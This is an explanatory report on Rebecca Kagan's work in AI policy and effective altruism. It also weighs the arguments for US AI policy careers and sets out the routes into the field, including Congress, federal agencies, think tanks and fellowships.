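# Rebecca Kagan and the case for working in AI policy

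## Rebecca Kagan's work and her EA Forum writing

Rebecca Kagan worked at a Washington think tank that studies AI and national security, helped run an experimental programme for new nonprofits, and sat on the board of one of the main organisations in effective altruism. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find the ways to do the most good and act on them through their donations or careers. Much of its debate takes place on the EA Forum, a public website where readers vote and comment on posts. Kagan has written there under her full name and as "rebecca", and is among the members who have urged readers towards careers in AI policy.

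A search of the EA Forum did not find the text of her post on AI policy careers, so its title, date, score and number of comments are unknown. The forum's *AI governance* page lists several hundred posts, none under either of her names. This report therefore attributes the arguments for such careers to the other writers who made them.

AI policy means work on the laws, rules and government decisions that shape how AI is built and used, such as drafting a bill on chip exports as a congressional aide. AI governance is broader and includes work outside government, such as writing an AI company's rules for releasing new models. The EA Forum's page defines it as the study of the norms, policies and institutions that can help humanity through the transition to a world with advanced AI, including global coordination on regulation and incentives for companies to be more cautious in their research.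 *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, which Cody Fenwick posted to the forum in September 2023, lists national governments and the organisations developing AI as the institutions likely to matter most, followed by some international bodies.

Technical safety research is another separate job, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, mostly through experiments and engineering. The career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which grew out of EA, treats it as a different path from the one in its *Working in US AI policy*. In practice the two overlap, because a rule that requires companies to test their models is of little use until somebody has worked out what the test should be.

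### Research at CSET

Kagan was an external affairs specialist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She has a degree in politics, philosophy and economics from Brown. External affairs staff at a think tank usually take its findings to officials, congressional offices and journalists, but Kagan also co-wrote three of CSET's studies.

CSET was new at the time. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, AI policy was a fairly niche topic when CSET's researchers began work in 2019, because AI systems could do little then and most policymakers were not thinking about them. CSET studied export controls, data protection and cybersecurity anyway. AI development then sped up, and the government sought expertise. CSET researchers testified to Congress on controlling exports of AI hardware, and its founding director, Jason Matheny, later took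 a post in the White House. 80,000 Hours recommends the career and chose this success story in hindsight, so it is little evidence of how many other groups prepared for government interest that never came. It does give a fair picture of where Kagan was working and how early she was in the field.

Two of her studies concern money. One used investment data on the leading US AI startups to find where their investors were based. This had practical importance because in 2018 Congress had widened the government's powers to review foreign stakes in American technology companies, including some minority stakes. Foreign investors made up a significant portion of the total, and China was the leading location among them. Most of the investors may still have been American, and the number of investors from a country does not measure how much money they put in or how much influence they gained over the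 company.

The other investment study covered corporations that buy stakes in startups, as opposed to venture capital funds. Corporate investors had funded 71 percent of the top US AI startups. Here too the figure counts companies, so a startup with one small corporate backer counts the same as one that a large technology firm largely pays for. Even so, it suggests close ties between the startups and established companies, so small AI firms may not be fully independent competitors to the big ones.

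The third study was a survey in which CSET asked AI professionals in US industry how they felt about working on projects funded by the Department of Defense. In 2018 thousands of Google employees had protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Commentators took this as a sign of a wider rift between the technology industry and the department. Most of the professionals surveyed were positive or neutral about such work, and they were more willing to do it when the project had a humanitarian use. The result suggests that the Google protesters did not represent the whole profession, though a general question about defence funding is a milder test than being assigned to a weapons project.

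### *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*

Kagan also co-authored *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report with nearly sixty authors, led by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The author list doesn't show who contributed which part.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" is about AI developers making promises that outsiders cannot check. By 2020 many companies had published principles committing them to safe, fair and private systems. But a customer who wanted to run confidential documents through a translation system still had to take the company's word on privacy, and a regulator could check little more. The paper proposes ten mechanisms to help developers make "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough for someone else to test against evidence. It groups the mechanisms into institutions, software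 and hardware.

The institutional proposals were these:

- audits by third parties;
- "red team" exercises, in which people attack a system in order to find its flaws;
- payments to outsiders who report bias or safety problems, on the model of the bounties that software firms pay for security bugs;
- a shared record of incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did.

On software, the paper recommended audit trails for safety-critical systems, so that investigators could reconstruct what had happened after a failure. It also recommended more research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and better tools for training models on sensitive data without exposing it.

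The hardware proposals were the least familiar at the time. One was to build security features into AI chips so that a company could prove claims about the software running on them. Another was for at least one laboratory to measure a single project's use of computing power in detail and report on whether others could do the same. A third was for governments to fund computing power for academics, on the grounds that university researchers could not test industry's claims without comparable resources.

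Several of these ideas later entered official policy. In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed with the White House on voluntary safeguards that included testing by outside experts and channels for reporting flaws. Other people had been calling for the same things, and it would be hard to show that the report caused any of it. The report also has limits. A company can prove that it ran a test even if the test was a poor one, and none of the ten mechanisms requires a developer to make any claims. Only law, or pressure from customers and investors, can make developers do so.

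### A year of longtermist entrepreneurship

From April 2020 to May 2021, Kagan ran the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project with Jade Leung and Ben Clifford. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The project tested ways to help people start nonprofits and companies with that aim. It was funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation close to EA that had also provided CSET's founding grant.

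Kagan, Leung and Clifford (2021) wrote *What we learned from a year incubating longtermist entrepreneurship* after the project closed. They had estimated the size of the market, interviewed potential users and run three pilot programmes, including a fellowship. They stopped after a year because of staffing and because they were unsure of the project's direction and value. The post is dated 30 August 2021 in the EA Forum's *Longtermist Entrepreneurship Fellowship* entry, and about a year later it had 191 points and 27 comments.

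The project never had a public website, and many readers had not heard of it before. The team explained in the comments that describing the work carefully, without overselling entrepreneurship, would have taken a lot of effort. They also said their aim had been to learn about incubation, not to achieve early successes. The number of organisations launched is therefore a poor measure of how the year went.

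One reader, An1lam, disagreed with much of the write-up after discussing it with another forum user. An1lam thought the programme had never committed much to the entrepreneurship part and had ended up looking like ordinary EA activity. On this view, the pilots' troubles were weak evidence about what holds back new longtermist organisations, and An1lam worried that a discouraging report might put off people who would have taken a different approach.

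Leung answered that nobody meant to discourage founders, and that the post was meant to tell the next person who tried an incubator what had already been tried. She accepted that EA could learn a great deal from entrepreneurs. But she did not think their usual cycle of building something, watching how it does and rebuilding it would carry over unchanged, because it suits software products and this field has different requirements. Both positions are reasonable, and a single year of pilots could not have settled the disagreement, because a new organisation that hopes to affect the long-run future may take many years to show whether it is doing any good, and may never show it.

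### Leaving the Effective Ventures board

Kagan also served on the board of Effective Ventures US until she resigned in 2023. It was one of two linked charities that acted as the legal home of several EA projects, including 80,000 Hours. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, Kagan (2024) attributed her resignation to "significant disagreements" with the board and EA's leaders over their actions before and after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. She wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs about him, promoted him as a good person, and then shown no interest in reform once the fraud came out. She asked for an external investigation of the mistakes, with public findings, and much more clarity about who, if anyone, leads EA and what they are responsible for.

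### US AI policy in the same years

Kagan's entrepreneurship post and her statement on the board are less than three years apart, but US AI policy changed a great deal between them. The change had begun slowly. When 80,000 Hours posted its case for building expertise in US AI policy on the forum in January 2019, the post drew 37 points and two comments. Federal action in the next few years was mostly about research and competition with China. Congress set up a national programme to coordinate AI research at the start of 2021, and the Commerce Department restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese buyers in October 2022. The White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that month, and NIST, the national standards agency, released a risk management framework in January 2023, but neither had legal force.

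By then ChatGPT was two months old. The posts that EA Forum readers shared in 2023 give a sense of how fast events moved. In March, an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments reached 220 points. (Scores from different years are only loosely comparable because the size of the forum's readership changed.) In April, another Commerce Department agency asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable, and in May the White House called in the heads of the leading companies, two months before the agreement on voluntary safeguards. In October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also gave agencies a long list of new tasks and directed them to hire people who could carry them out.

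Industry had noticed too, and in May 2024 forum members were sharing a Politico article about a new wave of AI lobbyists gaining the upper hand in Washington. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill aimed at the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and a month later Axios reported that the US AI Safety Institute, the government body set up to test advanced models, would be "gutted". In May 2025, one of the more popular posts on the forum's AI governance page was activist Holly Elmore's appeal to call senators and oppose preemption, which would have stopped states from making their own AI rules.

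Advice to go into AI policy depends a good deal on when it was written. In 2019, entering the field was a bet that government would one day need people who understood the technology. In 2023 there was a policy window, a short period in which a change becomes politically possible, and the people best placed to use it were mostly those who had made that bet several years before. By 2025, much of the work was defending what those earlier arrivals had achieved.

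## Does working in AI policy reduce the risks from AI?

80,000 Hours made a detailed case for the career in *Working in US AI policy*, published in 2019 and revised in July 2023. It argues that government decisions will affect how dangerous advanced AI turns out to be, that government has too few people who understand the problem, and that people who worry about AI's long-term effects, as many EA Forum readers do, would be good at the work. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than the evidence that forum readers would make better officials than the people already there.

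### The argument for government work

The argument starts with competition. Suppose two companies are each close to finishing a valuable new AI system. Both would be better off if both spent another six months on testing. But either could win the market by skipping the tests, and each fears that the other will, so both release early. 80,000 Hours calls this a race to the bottom on safety. Rival governments can end up in the same position, and a mistaken belief that the other side is racing may be enough to start a race.

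A government can change these incentives. If the law makes every developer run the same tests, no company gains by skipping them. A government can also make the race worse, for example by paying companies to beat a foreign rival while requiring little of them on safety. 80,000 Hours lists several policies that affect the race, including visa rules for AI researchers, public spending on AI research and controls on foreign investment in AI startups, which Kagan had studied at CSET.

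The US government has the power to reduce or increase the risks from AI. Its 2023 budget was about $6.4 trillion, roughly the combined revenue of the world's 19 largest companies. It can tax, regulate, bring antitrust cases and require firms to put government orders first. Because it also has jurisdiction over the most prominent AI companies and the chip supply chain, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes it as probably the most consequential AI regulator in the world. Early decisions may matter more than they seem to at the time. For instance, once Congress has made one agency responsible for a subject, later officials may find it hard to transfer that responsibility to another.

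80,000 Hours reasons that at least 20 senior government offices are likely to deal with advanced AI, and that each should have someone who knows the subject. If a newcomer has about a 10 percent chance of reaching a senior post, filling 20 such posts would take about 200 newcomers.

The 10 percent is a guess, but it can be roughly checked against figures for the Senior Executive Service (SES), the layer of about 7,000 posts just below the president's political appointees. 80,000 Hours estimates that an average federal employee in Washington will spend 6 percent of a career in the SES, but the head counts in the same article, 7,000 posts and 370,000 employees, give a figure closer to 2 percent. Few people enter the SES early in their careers. If those who enter stay for a fifth of their careers, 2 percent of everyone's working time corresponds to 10 percent of the people, so the guess is reasonable.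 A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes everyone who reaches a senior post will work in one of the 20 offices that matter. If only half do, government needs 400 newcomers.

Staff in government and at leading AI companies told 80,000 Hours that they struggled to hire people with AI expertise, and speakers at every national security and technology conference it attended made the same complaint. 80,000 Hours thought much of this demand was for engineers and other technical specialists. A shortage of engineers is a weak reason for a politics graduate to apply, but employers also seemed to want policy staff who understood the technology.

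80,000 Hours thinks that too few officials are considering catastrophic risks, and that good outcomes are more likely if more of them do. But it admits that it doesn't know how much concern for the long term would help someone make better decisions than a typical talented official. This is a large gap in the argument that EA Forum readers in particular should go into government. A reader who takes a government job usually displaces another applicant, so their impact depends on how differently that applicant would have done the job.

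The career has a decent fallback. Someone who joins the government to work on AI but never gets the chance can still work on preventing pandemics or wars between great powers, or leave with management experience that other employers want.

### What the doubters say

80,000 Hours itself expects most people who follow its advice to have little effect. To make a large difference, an official has to be in the right office when a decision comes up, and has to choose well. AI also has to be capable of great harm or great benefit, the coordination problem has to be hard but solvable, and some decisions have to set the later course. If each of these five conditions independently had an even chance of holding, all five would hold about 3 percent of the time. Those chances are only illustrative, but they show why 80,000 Hours calls the career high-risk and high-reward. It recommends the career because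 the benefit could be very large. Reasoning like this can justify almost any long shot, so a reader needs some reason to think the chance is 3 percent and not a hundredth of that.

Governments may also not play a central role in AI's development. An army can buy AI weapons from contractors without becoming expert in the technology, and a government that wants economic growth has more reason to help its AI companies than to restrict them. 80,000 Hours advised readers in 2023 to prefer a policy job at a top AI company to a similarly senior one in Washington, partly because the companies were more relevant to AI's development in the near term. By 2024, Akash was urging people at the companies to seriously consider leaving for government work (*Akash's Shortform*). His impression was that company staff had already thought a great deal about advanced AI and that competition dominated their decisions,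 while governments were still undecided and so easier to influence. Governments can also restrict AI without building it, as the 2022 controls on chip sales to China showed.

Even a willing government may be unable to stop other countries from racing to build advanced AI. 80,000 Hours concedes that the record on hard international problems is poor. Countries have negotiated over carbon emissions for about three decades, and global emissions were still rising when it revised the article in 2023. The Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989, did sharply cut the gases that destroy the ozone layer, but replacing those was arguably much easier than replacing fossil fuels. One advantage AI has over both is that only a few countries and companies may be able to build the most advanced systems. They would still need ways to check that the others were keeping their promises, and most of the verification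 methods that Kagan and her co-authors proposed in 2020 were at an early stage.

Others think more people should go into technical safety research instead. Trevor Levin argued for this in June 2022 in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (86 points and 40 comments on the EA Forum). That November, Akash argued the opposite in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (107 points and 31 comments). If nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, no law can make companies do it, and policy can at most delay such systems. The value of a delay depends on whether enough people are doing safety research to make progress in that time.

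Someone choosing between technical research and policy work can switch later. 80,000 Hours wants more policy staff with a technical background, so a year or two of research would be useful even to someone who then moved into government. Moving from government to research is probably harder, which is a good reason for someone with the aptitude for both to try research first.

In 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Ben Pace, who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, held a public debate in Berkeley on how valuable it is for people to go into AI policy and strategy. Ngo was optimistic and Pace was pessimistic. They attempted a "double crux", an exercise in which two people look for a claim that both their positions depend on, so that settling it would change one person's mind. They didn't come close to finding one. After much more discussion, they traced their disagreement to general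 questions about where impact comes from. Ngo wrote these up, and Pace endorsed the wording as broadly accurate, though not perfect.

One forum reader sided with Ngo because governments have so much influence and the nature of AI risk is so uncertain. The reader attributed the disagreement to different views on timelines (how soon advanced AI will arrive), takeoff speeds (how fast it will then improve) and the sources of risk. These views affect how much policy can help. If advanced AI arrives in two years and improves within weeks, legislators won't have time to react, and a few engineers and executives will make the important decisions. Legislators would have time to pass laws and correct them if it developed over decades. The source of risk matters because rules can do more about companies that neglect safety than about an unsolved technical problem.

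### Can one official change the outcome?

Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees whom 80,000 Hours interviewed could describe a time when they had made a big difference. Some said they had started programmes worth tens of millions of dollars, and others said they had saved hundreds of millions or redirected billions. 80,000 Hours could not check these stories, and people tend to overrate their own part in a group decision. The stories are more believable because the officials more often took credit for stopping a harmful policy than for creating a good one. Elected politicians have to cover every subject, so they rely on specialists to tell them what a proposal would do, and a specialist who spots a serious flaw has a fair chance of getting it fixed.

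80,000 Hours also tried to estimate influence by dividing the federal discretionary budget, the part Congress sets each year, by the number of people at each level of government. This gave $700,000 a year for the average federal employee and $425 million for each of about 4,000 political appointees. The article puts the budget at $1.2 trillion, but its results imply a total of about $1.7 trillion. Using the lower figure, each appointee's share is $300 million. Neither version is a good guide to influence, because the method counts the same dollar at several levels, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and officials have little say over money that Congress has already assigned to a purpose. Some of the most valuable work, such as negotiating a safety agreement with another country, might also cost very little.

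Getting congressional staff to listen seems fairly easy. A commenter replying to a post on *Yanni Kyriacos's Shortform* quoted Akash's account of a trip to Washington in May and June 2023, when he was at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. He sent a short mass email to congressional staff who worked on technology and was impressed by how many replied. ChatGPT was about six months old and staff had good reason to want a briefing, so the same email might get fewer replies when AI is getting less attention. Getting replies and meetings is also far from getting a law changed.

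A new administration can undo policy work even after it becomes a federal rule. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world. Its staff had sorted countries into tiers and worked out caps and exemptions for them. Four months later, in May, the Trump administration rescinded the rule and allowed chip sales to Gulf states, according to a newsletter that the Center for AI Safety posted on the EA Forum.

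By January 2026 Kagan was a senior policy adviser in the same department. She was scheduled to speak at Harvard that month in the Berkman Klein Center's talk *Under the Hood of AI Policymaking*, about how officials make AI decisions, who takes part and how agencies coordinate.

Accounts from insiders are useful, but a paper trail would be better evidence. To show that one official changed a rule, a researcher would want the successive drafts, a record of who asked for each change, and ideally an account from someone who opposed the official's change. Even then, the next-best candidate for the job might have asked for the same thing. Policy fellowships, which place experts in government offices for a limited time, could provide a fairer test when more offices want a fellow than can have one. Researchers could compare the AI bills and amendments from offices that got a fellow with those from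 similar offices that didn't.

### Can well-meant policy do harm?

The officials who told 80,000 Hours about stopping harmful policies said that their colleagues usually hadn't intended the harm. Newcomers worried about AI could also do unintended harm, and competition with China is an obvious example. A warning that China is catching up will get the attention of a busy official who has no time for speculation about future AI. But it may also convince people in both governments that they are in a race, which is the danger that 80,000 Hours wants policy staff to reduce.

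Rules can also depend on measurements that nobody knows how to make. Marcel2, a forum user, doubts that the standards agency NIST is well suited to measuring the complex qualities of language models, and thinks people overrate it because of its work testing face recognition software. There is a definite answer to whether a program has matched two photographs correctly, but often not to whether a chatbot is fair or safe. Marcel2 also points out that government moves slowly compared with AI, and suggests that federal money for private or academic benchmarks might work better. If a law required companies to pass an official test that measured the wrong thing, a dangerous model could pass, and its developer could cite the result as proof of safety.

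Experts can disagree even about whether a policy will help or hurt. Supporters of the AI Diffusion Rule expected it to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Opponents, including the chipmaker Nvidia, expected it to drive those countries towards Chinese suppliers. The government withdrew the rule days before most companies had to comply, so nobody found out who was right.

The risk of doing harm is a good reason to be careful about which proposals to support, but a poor reason to stay out of policy altogether. Other people will write the rules anyway, and much of the good that officials reported doing came from catching mistakes. A careful person who mainly blocks bad ideas may be more useful than an enthusiast promoting a bill.

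Better records would help show which policies backfire. Before a rule takes effect, policymakers could write down how they expect companies and foreign governments to respond, then check those predictions a year or two later. Rules with a numerical cut-off also allow a comparison. Biden's 2023 order applied its reporting requirement to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In principle, researchers could have compared the safety testing of models above and below that threshold, but few if any models crossed it before President Trump revoked the order.

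### Is there time to build a career?

Someone who starts a two-year master's degree in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2029. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the company succeeds, AI could speed up its own development, and the most important decisions about AI might come soon afterwards, before the graduate has found a first job.

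The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates for a broader milestone, when AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of predicting world events) said 2047. On that schedule, the same graduate would have about two decades to rise through government.

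Both dates could be right, because AI may learn to do AI research long before it outperforms the best lawyers and accountants. OpenAI's date is also a goal rather than a prediction, and an AI company has commercial reasons to sound ambitious, though OpenAI said in September that it had met its earlier goal of an "automated research intern". The experts and superforecasters made their predictions in April and May, before that announcement. If automated research works as well as OpenAI hopes, the gap between the two milestones could be short.

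A job-seeker can't tell from either milestone when the main policy decisions will come. Governments may act years ahead of a technology, or only after an accident. 80,000 Hours warns that it can take longer to reach an influential position in government than in other industries. Rising through a think tank or university and then taking a political appointment can be quicker, but the competition is extreme. CSET's researchers had the advantage of starting in 2019, when few other people were interested.

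The advice should therefore depend on a person's age and experience. A lawyer with ten years at a federal agency could move to AI work within months and be useful even if OpenAI meets its target. An 18-year-old who plans to become a senior official is betting that important decisions will remain to be made in the 2040s. That is a reasonable bet if the forecasters are right, and the fallback careers make it less harmful if they are wrong, but anyone confident that the decisive years are 2027 to 2030 shouldn't plan on it.

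It will be clear in March 2028 whether OpenAI met its target. Until then, it would help to know how long the people who drafted the main AI rules since 2022 had worked in government. If many had been there for only a year or two, newcomers can still hope to have influence soon. If most had been there for fifteen years, a student starting now can hope to have influence in time only if the later dates are right.

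## Where to work in AI policy and how to gain experience

In *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, a 2026 article for 80,000 Hours, Aaron Gertler argues that US AI policy can be a highly effective career but that some roles are much more promising than others. He recommends choosing jobs more carefully and being ready for policy windows. *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)*, an earlier EA Forum post, is much more optimistic. It draws on talks by about a dozen policy professionals and concludes that an enormous impact is "very feasible, and not even very rare in this community". However, organisers tend to invite speakers whose careers have gone well, so the talks are poor evidence of how often people fail.

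Gertler refers readers to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a longer guide from November 2025. It has five rules for picking a job: build career capital (skills, contacts, credentials and reputation), work backwards from the most important problems, find places with real power, prepare for policy windows, and consider personal fit.

### Picking an office

Working backwards means starting from a danger, asking which policies would reduce it, and finding out who controls those policies. Someone most worried about terrorists using AI might favour laws that make companies liable when their systems cause serious harm, which would probably go through the judiciary committees in Congress. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control might prefer compulsory safety tests before release, and these might fall to the Commerce Department. Someone who fears a war over AI might want an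 international agreement, which State Department diplomats would help negotiate.

Some offices have legal power and others have only influence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can stop a company from selling chips abroad. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy can't, but it has brought agencies together to work on methods for evaluating AI. An applicant can look up an office's legal powers, but its influence is harder to judge from outside, so it helps to talk to people who have worked there.

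An office's name can be misleading too. One House subcommittee has artificial intelligence in its title, but most of its AI work concerns copyright and patents, as 80,000 Hours points out in its 2026 review of government careers. The appropriations committees control the money for AI research and for the agencies that would enforce any rules, though they sound less relevant.

Opportunities to change policy can arise with little warning. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, his novel about the packing plants. When COVID-19 arrived, officials turned to people who had already spent years on biosecurity. Someone who starts learning about AI policy after an AI disaster will probably be too late to shape the response. Nobody can predict which office will lead that response,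 so 80,000 Hours recommends building skills and contacts that would be useful in several.

### Where the jobs are

About 2,000 people work in the Executive Office of the President, usually known as the White House, and help oversee an executive branch of about three million people. They can act within hours in an emergency. Few people start their careers there, and most political appointments end by the time the administration does. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that even the calmer parts of the working day were "wow-this-is-a-lot." Under President Biden, 41 percent of mid-level and senior staff had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21 percent in President Trump's first term, so the value of an elite degree depends partly on who is president.

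Federal departments have far more staff and money. Commerce is a strong choice for someone worried about AI safety because it runs the chip export controls and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. CAISI tests advanced models, and its work includes developing tests for misuse and loss of control.

Federal departments spent about $11 billion on autonomous military systems in 2024, roughly 160 times what they spent on national AI research institutes. Advice on working at the Department of Defense, which President Trump renamed the Department of War in September 2025, is mixed. The 2025 guide names it among the most promising departments. In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours warns of significant potential for harm there and says it hasn't recommended many of the department's jobs. An applicant would need to know what a particular office does before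 deciding which advice applies.

In Congress, all else being equal, Senate offices matter more than House offices, committees more than members' personal offices, and the majority party more than the minority. Committee staff are more involved in writing bills, and their jobs are harder to get. People often start by working for a member who is active on AI and move to a committee later. Elections can change how much a job matters, because the party that wins a majority takes over the committee chairs and decides which bills come to a vote. Newly elected members also need to hire a full staff.

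State governments are easier to enter and often move faster. In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. New York followed with the RAISE Act a few months later. States need staff to carry out these laws. Effective Altruism's *Information Technology Specialist / Cyber Policy and Strategy Planner*, a listing with a September 2026 deadline, advertised a full-time job in Sacramento reviewing incident reports for a statewide AI safety programme, presumably the one SB 53 created.

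The federal government may override the state AI laws that such jobs depend on. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on these laws from the budget bill. That December, however, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at weakening them through lawsuits and conditions on federal funding.

Think tanks and advocacy groups have no legal power, and their influence comes in bursts. Andrew Selee, a former executive at the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, said that if success means getting policies implemented, "most would probably fail most of the time". 80,000 Hours thinks the main benefit for a junior researcher is career capital. Many junior congressional staff come from think tanks, and a senior colleague who gets a post in a new administration sometimes brings junior researchers along.

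### Who can apply

Most federal jobs require US citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there. Some congressional offices can hire green card holders, and many think tanks are open to other foreigners. US Policy Careers, an EA Forum account that gives career advice, told a reader that citizenship is generally a bigger barrier than a security clearance. It added that moving to the US could still be worthwhile for someone who eventually became a citizen, especially if they could do valuable work at a think tank or nonprofit in the meantime. Naturalisation usually takes at least five years from the date of a green card, so the advice suits people who expect that there will still be important decisions to make in the 2030s.

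A security clearance can take from a few months to more than a year, and 80,000 Hours suggests applying for jobs that need one at least nine months before the intended start. Current use of illegal drugs, including marijuana in states that have legalised it, generally disqualifies an applicant.

Party loyalty matters in Congress and in political appointments. Only about one in 750 executive branch employees is a political appointee, but in the White House the share is about one in nine. A student who donates to a candidate may lose a later chance to work for the other party. Civil servants are formally nonpartisan and stay when the president changes, though some analysts think the Trump administration has also brought political vetting into civil service hiring.

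Agencies were slow to hire even before 2025, when President Trump froze most civilian hiring from January to October. He also ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had brought people with new graduate degrees into government since the 1970s. In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step into AI policy, because reaching a senior position usually takes a long time.

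People who work in AI policy can also do harm. An official who ties AI safety to one political camp gives the other camp a reason to dismiss it. Officials can also give the impression that somebody is managing a risk when nobody is. Even a popular law can fail to address the main problem. For example, Congress passed major opioid laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl kept deaths rising until 2022. A think tank can correct a misguided report much more easily than a government can reverse a bad policy, so a beginner who is unsure of their own judgement has some reason to start outside government.

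### Fellowships and other ways in

A policy fellowship avoids some of these barriers. An outside programme often pays the fellow's salary, so the office gets an expert at no cost. According to 80,000 Hours, Horizon, TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) all pay the salaries of fellows in Congress, and it recommends the first two to people who want to work on AI soon. Some fellowships accept college graduates, but many require an advanced degree. AAAS has long asked for a doctorate, or a master's in engineering plus three years of work.

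Horizon selects for ambition and humility, which its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot discussed on the podcast episode *Doing big things in policy*. Humility is useful in Congress because staff can stop inviting an engineer who treats them as ignorant. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for Horizon's AI fellows in congressional offices. Some people saw a conflict of interest in a private funder supporting staff who advise on legislation. A fellow should expect questions about this and be open about who pays them.

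States have begun to offer placements too. Effective Altruism's *AI Policy Fellow, California Department of Technology*, another job listing, sought a mid-career AI expert to work full-time on the state's AI governance and safety from May 2026 to June 2027. People who can't leave their jobs have fewer choices, but Horizon runs a part-time, remote Career Accelerator for people at any career stage, with individual mentoring and help with applications. A guide for Washington interns by Jarom, a Horizon staff member, advertised places until 21 June 2026.

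In *Additional resources on US policy careers*, Masley (2025) recommends the free guides at Emerging Tech Policy Careers to people who ask him for advice as director of EA DC, a local effective altruism group. Horizon also runs that website. A newcomer could easily get their reading, mentoring and first placement from the same organisation, so it would help to consult a few officials who have no connection with it.

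### Any good policy job, or AI at once?

People entering AI policy can take the best policy job on offer, learn how government works and move to AI later, or they can aim straight for the few posts likely to matter for AI. 80,000 Hours mostly favours the first plan for beginners. An intern in Congress will spend much of their time answering phones and won't get to specialise in AI, but may gain contacts and practical knowledge that speed up a career more than a poorly connected AI job would. *Why More EAs Should Work in Government*, an EA Forum post, argues that EA advisers recommend government for particular causes, such as AI and biosecurity, but undervalue government work in general.

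Gertler's argument supports the second plan. If only some roles matter, time spent in other roles helps only if it leads to one of them. People who start in transport or farm policy may also come to like it, or become known for it, and never leave.

80,000 Hours recommends that people who expect the important decisions within three to five years start working on AI earlier, while still building career capital. They might choose a short or part-time master's instead of a law degree or a PhD, which can take more than six years. They might also take a fellowship, or a congressional job that needs only a bachelor's degree. 80,000 Hours still thinks some preparation is worthwhile for most people, except those confident that AI will match human abilities by about 2027. In its experience, people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy.

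People following either plan would often apply for the same jobs. A junior job with a senator on the commerce committee, which handles AI research and industry standards, provides both general experience and a chance to work on AI. The plans conflict when the choice is between, for example, a transport job with a respected senator and an AI job at a nonprofit that few officials have heard of. The transport job is probably better for a 22-year-old who sets a date for moving on. The nonprofit might suit an experienced lobbyist, who already has the contacts and needs to learn about AI.

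A person's first employer doesn't have to determine the rest of their career. Brundage (2024), in *FAQs and general advice on AI policy*, lists his own experience at OpenAI, two universities, the Department of Energy and various think tanks. He warns that this background probably biases his advice. Few newcomers could copy his path, but it shows that people can move between these kinds of employers.

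### Two applicants and four options

Suppose two US citizens are looking for work at the end of 2026. One is 22 and will finish a politics degree in May 2027. The other is 38, with a master's in engineering and ten years of experience building machine learning systems. Neither has ties to a political party. The table is based mainly on the requirements and career routes that 80,000 Hours describes.

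| Option | What it requires | How long it takes | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional office | Few formal credentials; willingness to work for one party | Two to three years from intern to an influential policy role, for a strong performer | Committee, agency or think tank jobs |
| Federal agency | Usually citizenship; often technical expertise or a clearance | Months to get hired, longer with a clearance; many years to rise from a junior post | Senior civil service, or research contractors such as RAND |
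| Think tank | Research and clear writing | No fixed term | Congress, or a political post alongside a senior colleague |
| Fellowship | Varies; many programmes want an advanced degree | Usually a year or two | A policy job, though without a guarantee |

Congress looks like the best place for the graduate to start. If they begin as an intern in summer 2027, they could have an influential role by 2029 or 2030. The pay will be low at first, and they will often work more than 60 hours a week. A think tank is a good second choice, especially for someone who doesn't want to pick a party yet. Joining one that summer would give them about eighteen months to publish and meet people before the next president takes office in January 2029, when thousands of political jobs will open. But 80,000 Hours thinks that three years in Congress often signals more practical knowledge than three years at a think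 tank. The graduate should apply for any fellowship that accepts a bachelor's degree, and wait until they have more experience before applying to the agencies.

The engineer should start with fellowships. An entry-level job in Congress would make little use of their ten years' experience, while a fellowship could put them in a congressional office as a technical expert. A one-year placement from September 2027 would end shortly before the 2028 election, leaving time to look for a permanent job before the new administration starts hiring.

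A technical post at CAISI would also be worth applying for. The warning against junior civil service jobs doesn't apply to someone with a lot of relevant experience, and an agency that tests AI models needs people who know how the models work. If neither application succeeds, a think tank would let the engineer build a reputation in policy without first getting a clearance.

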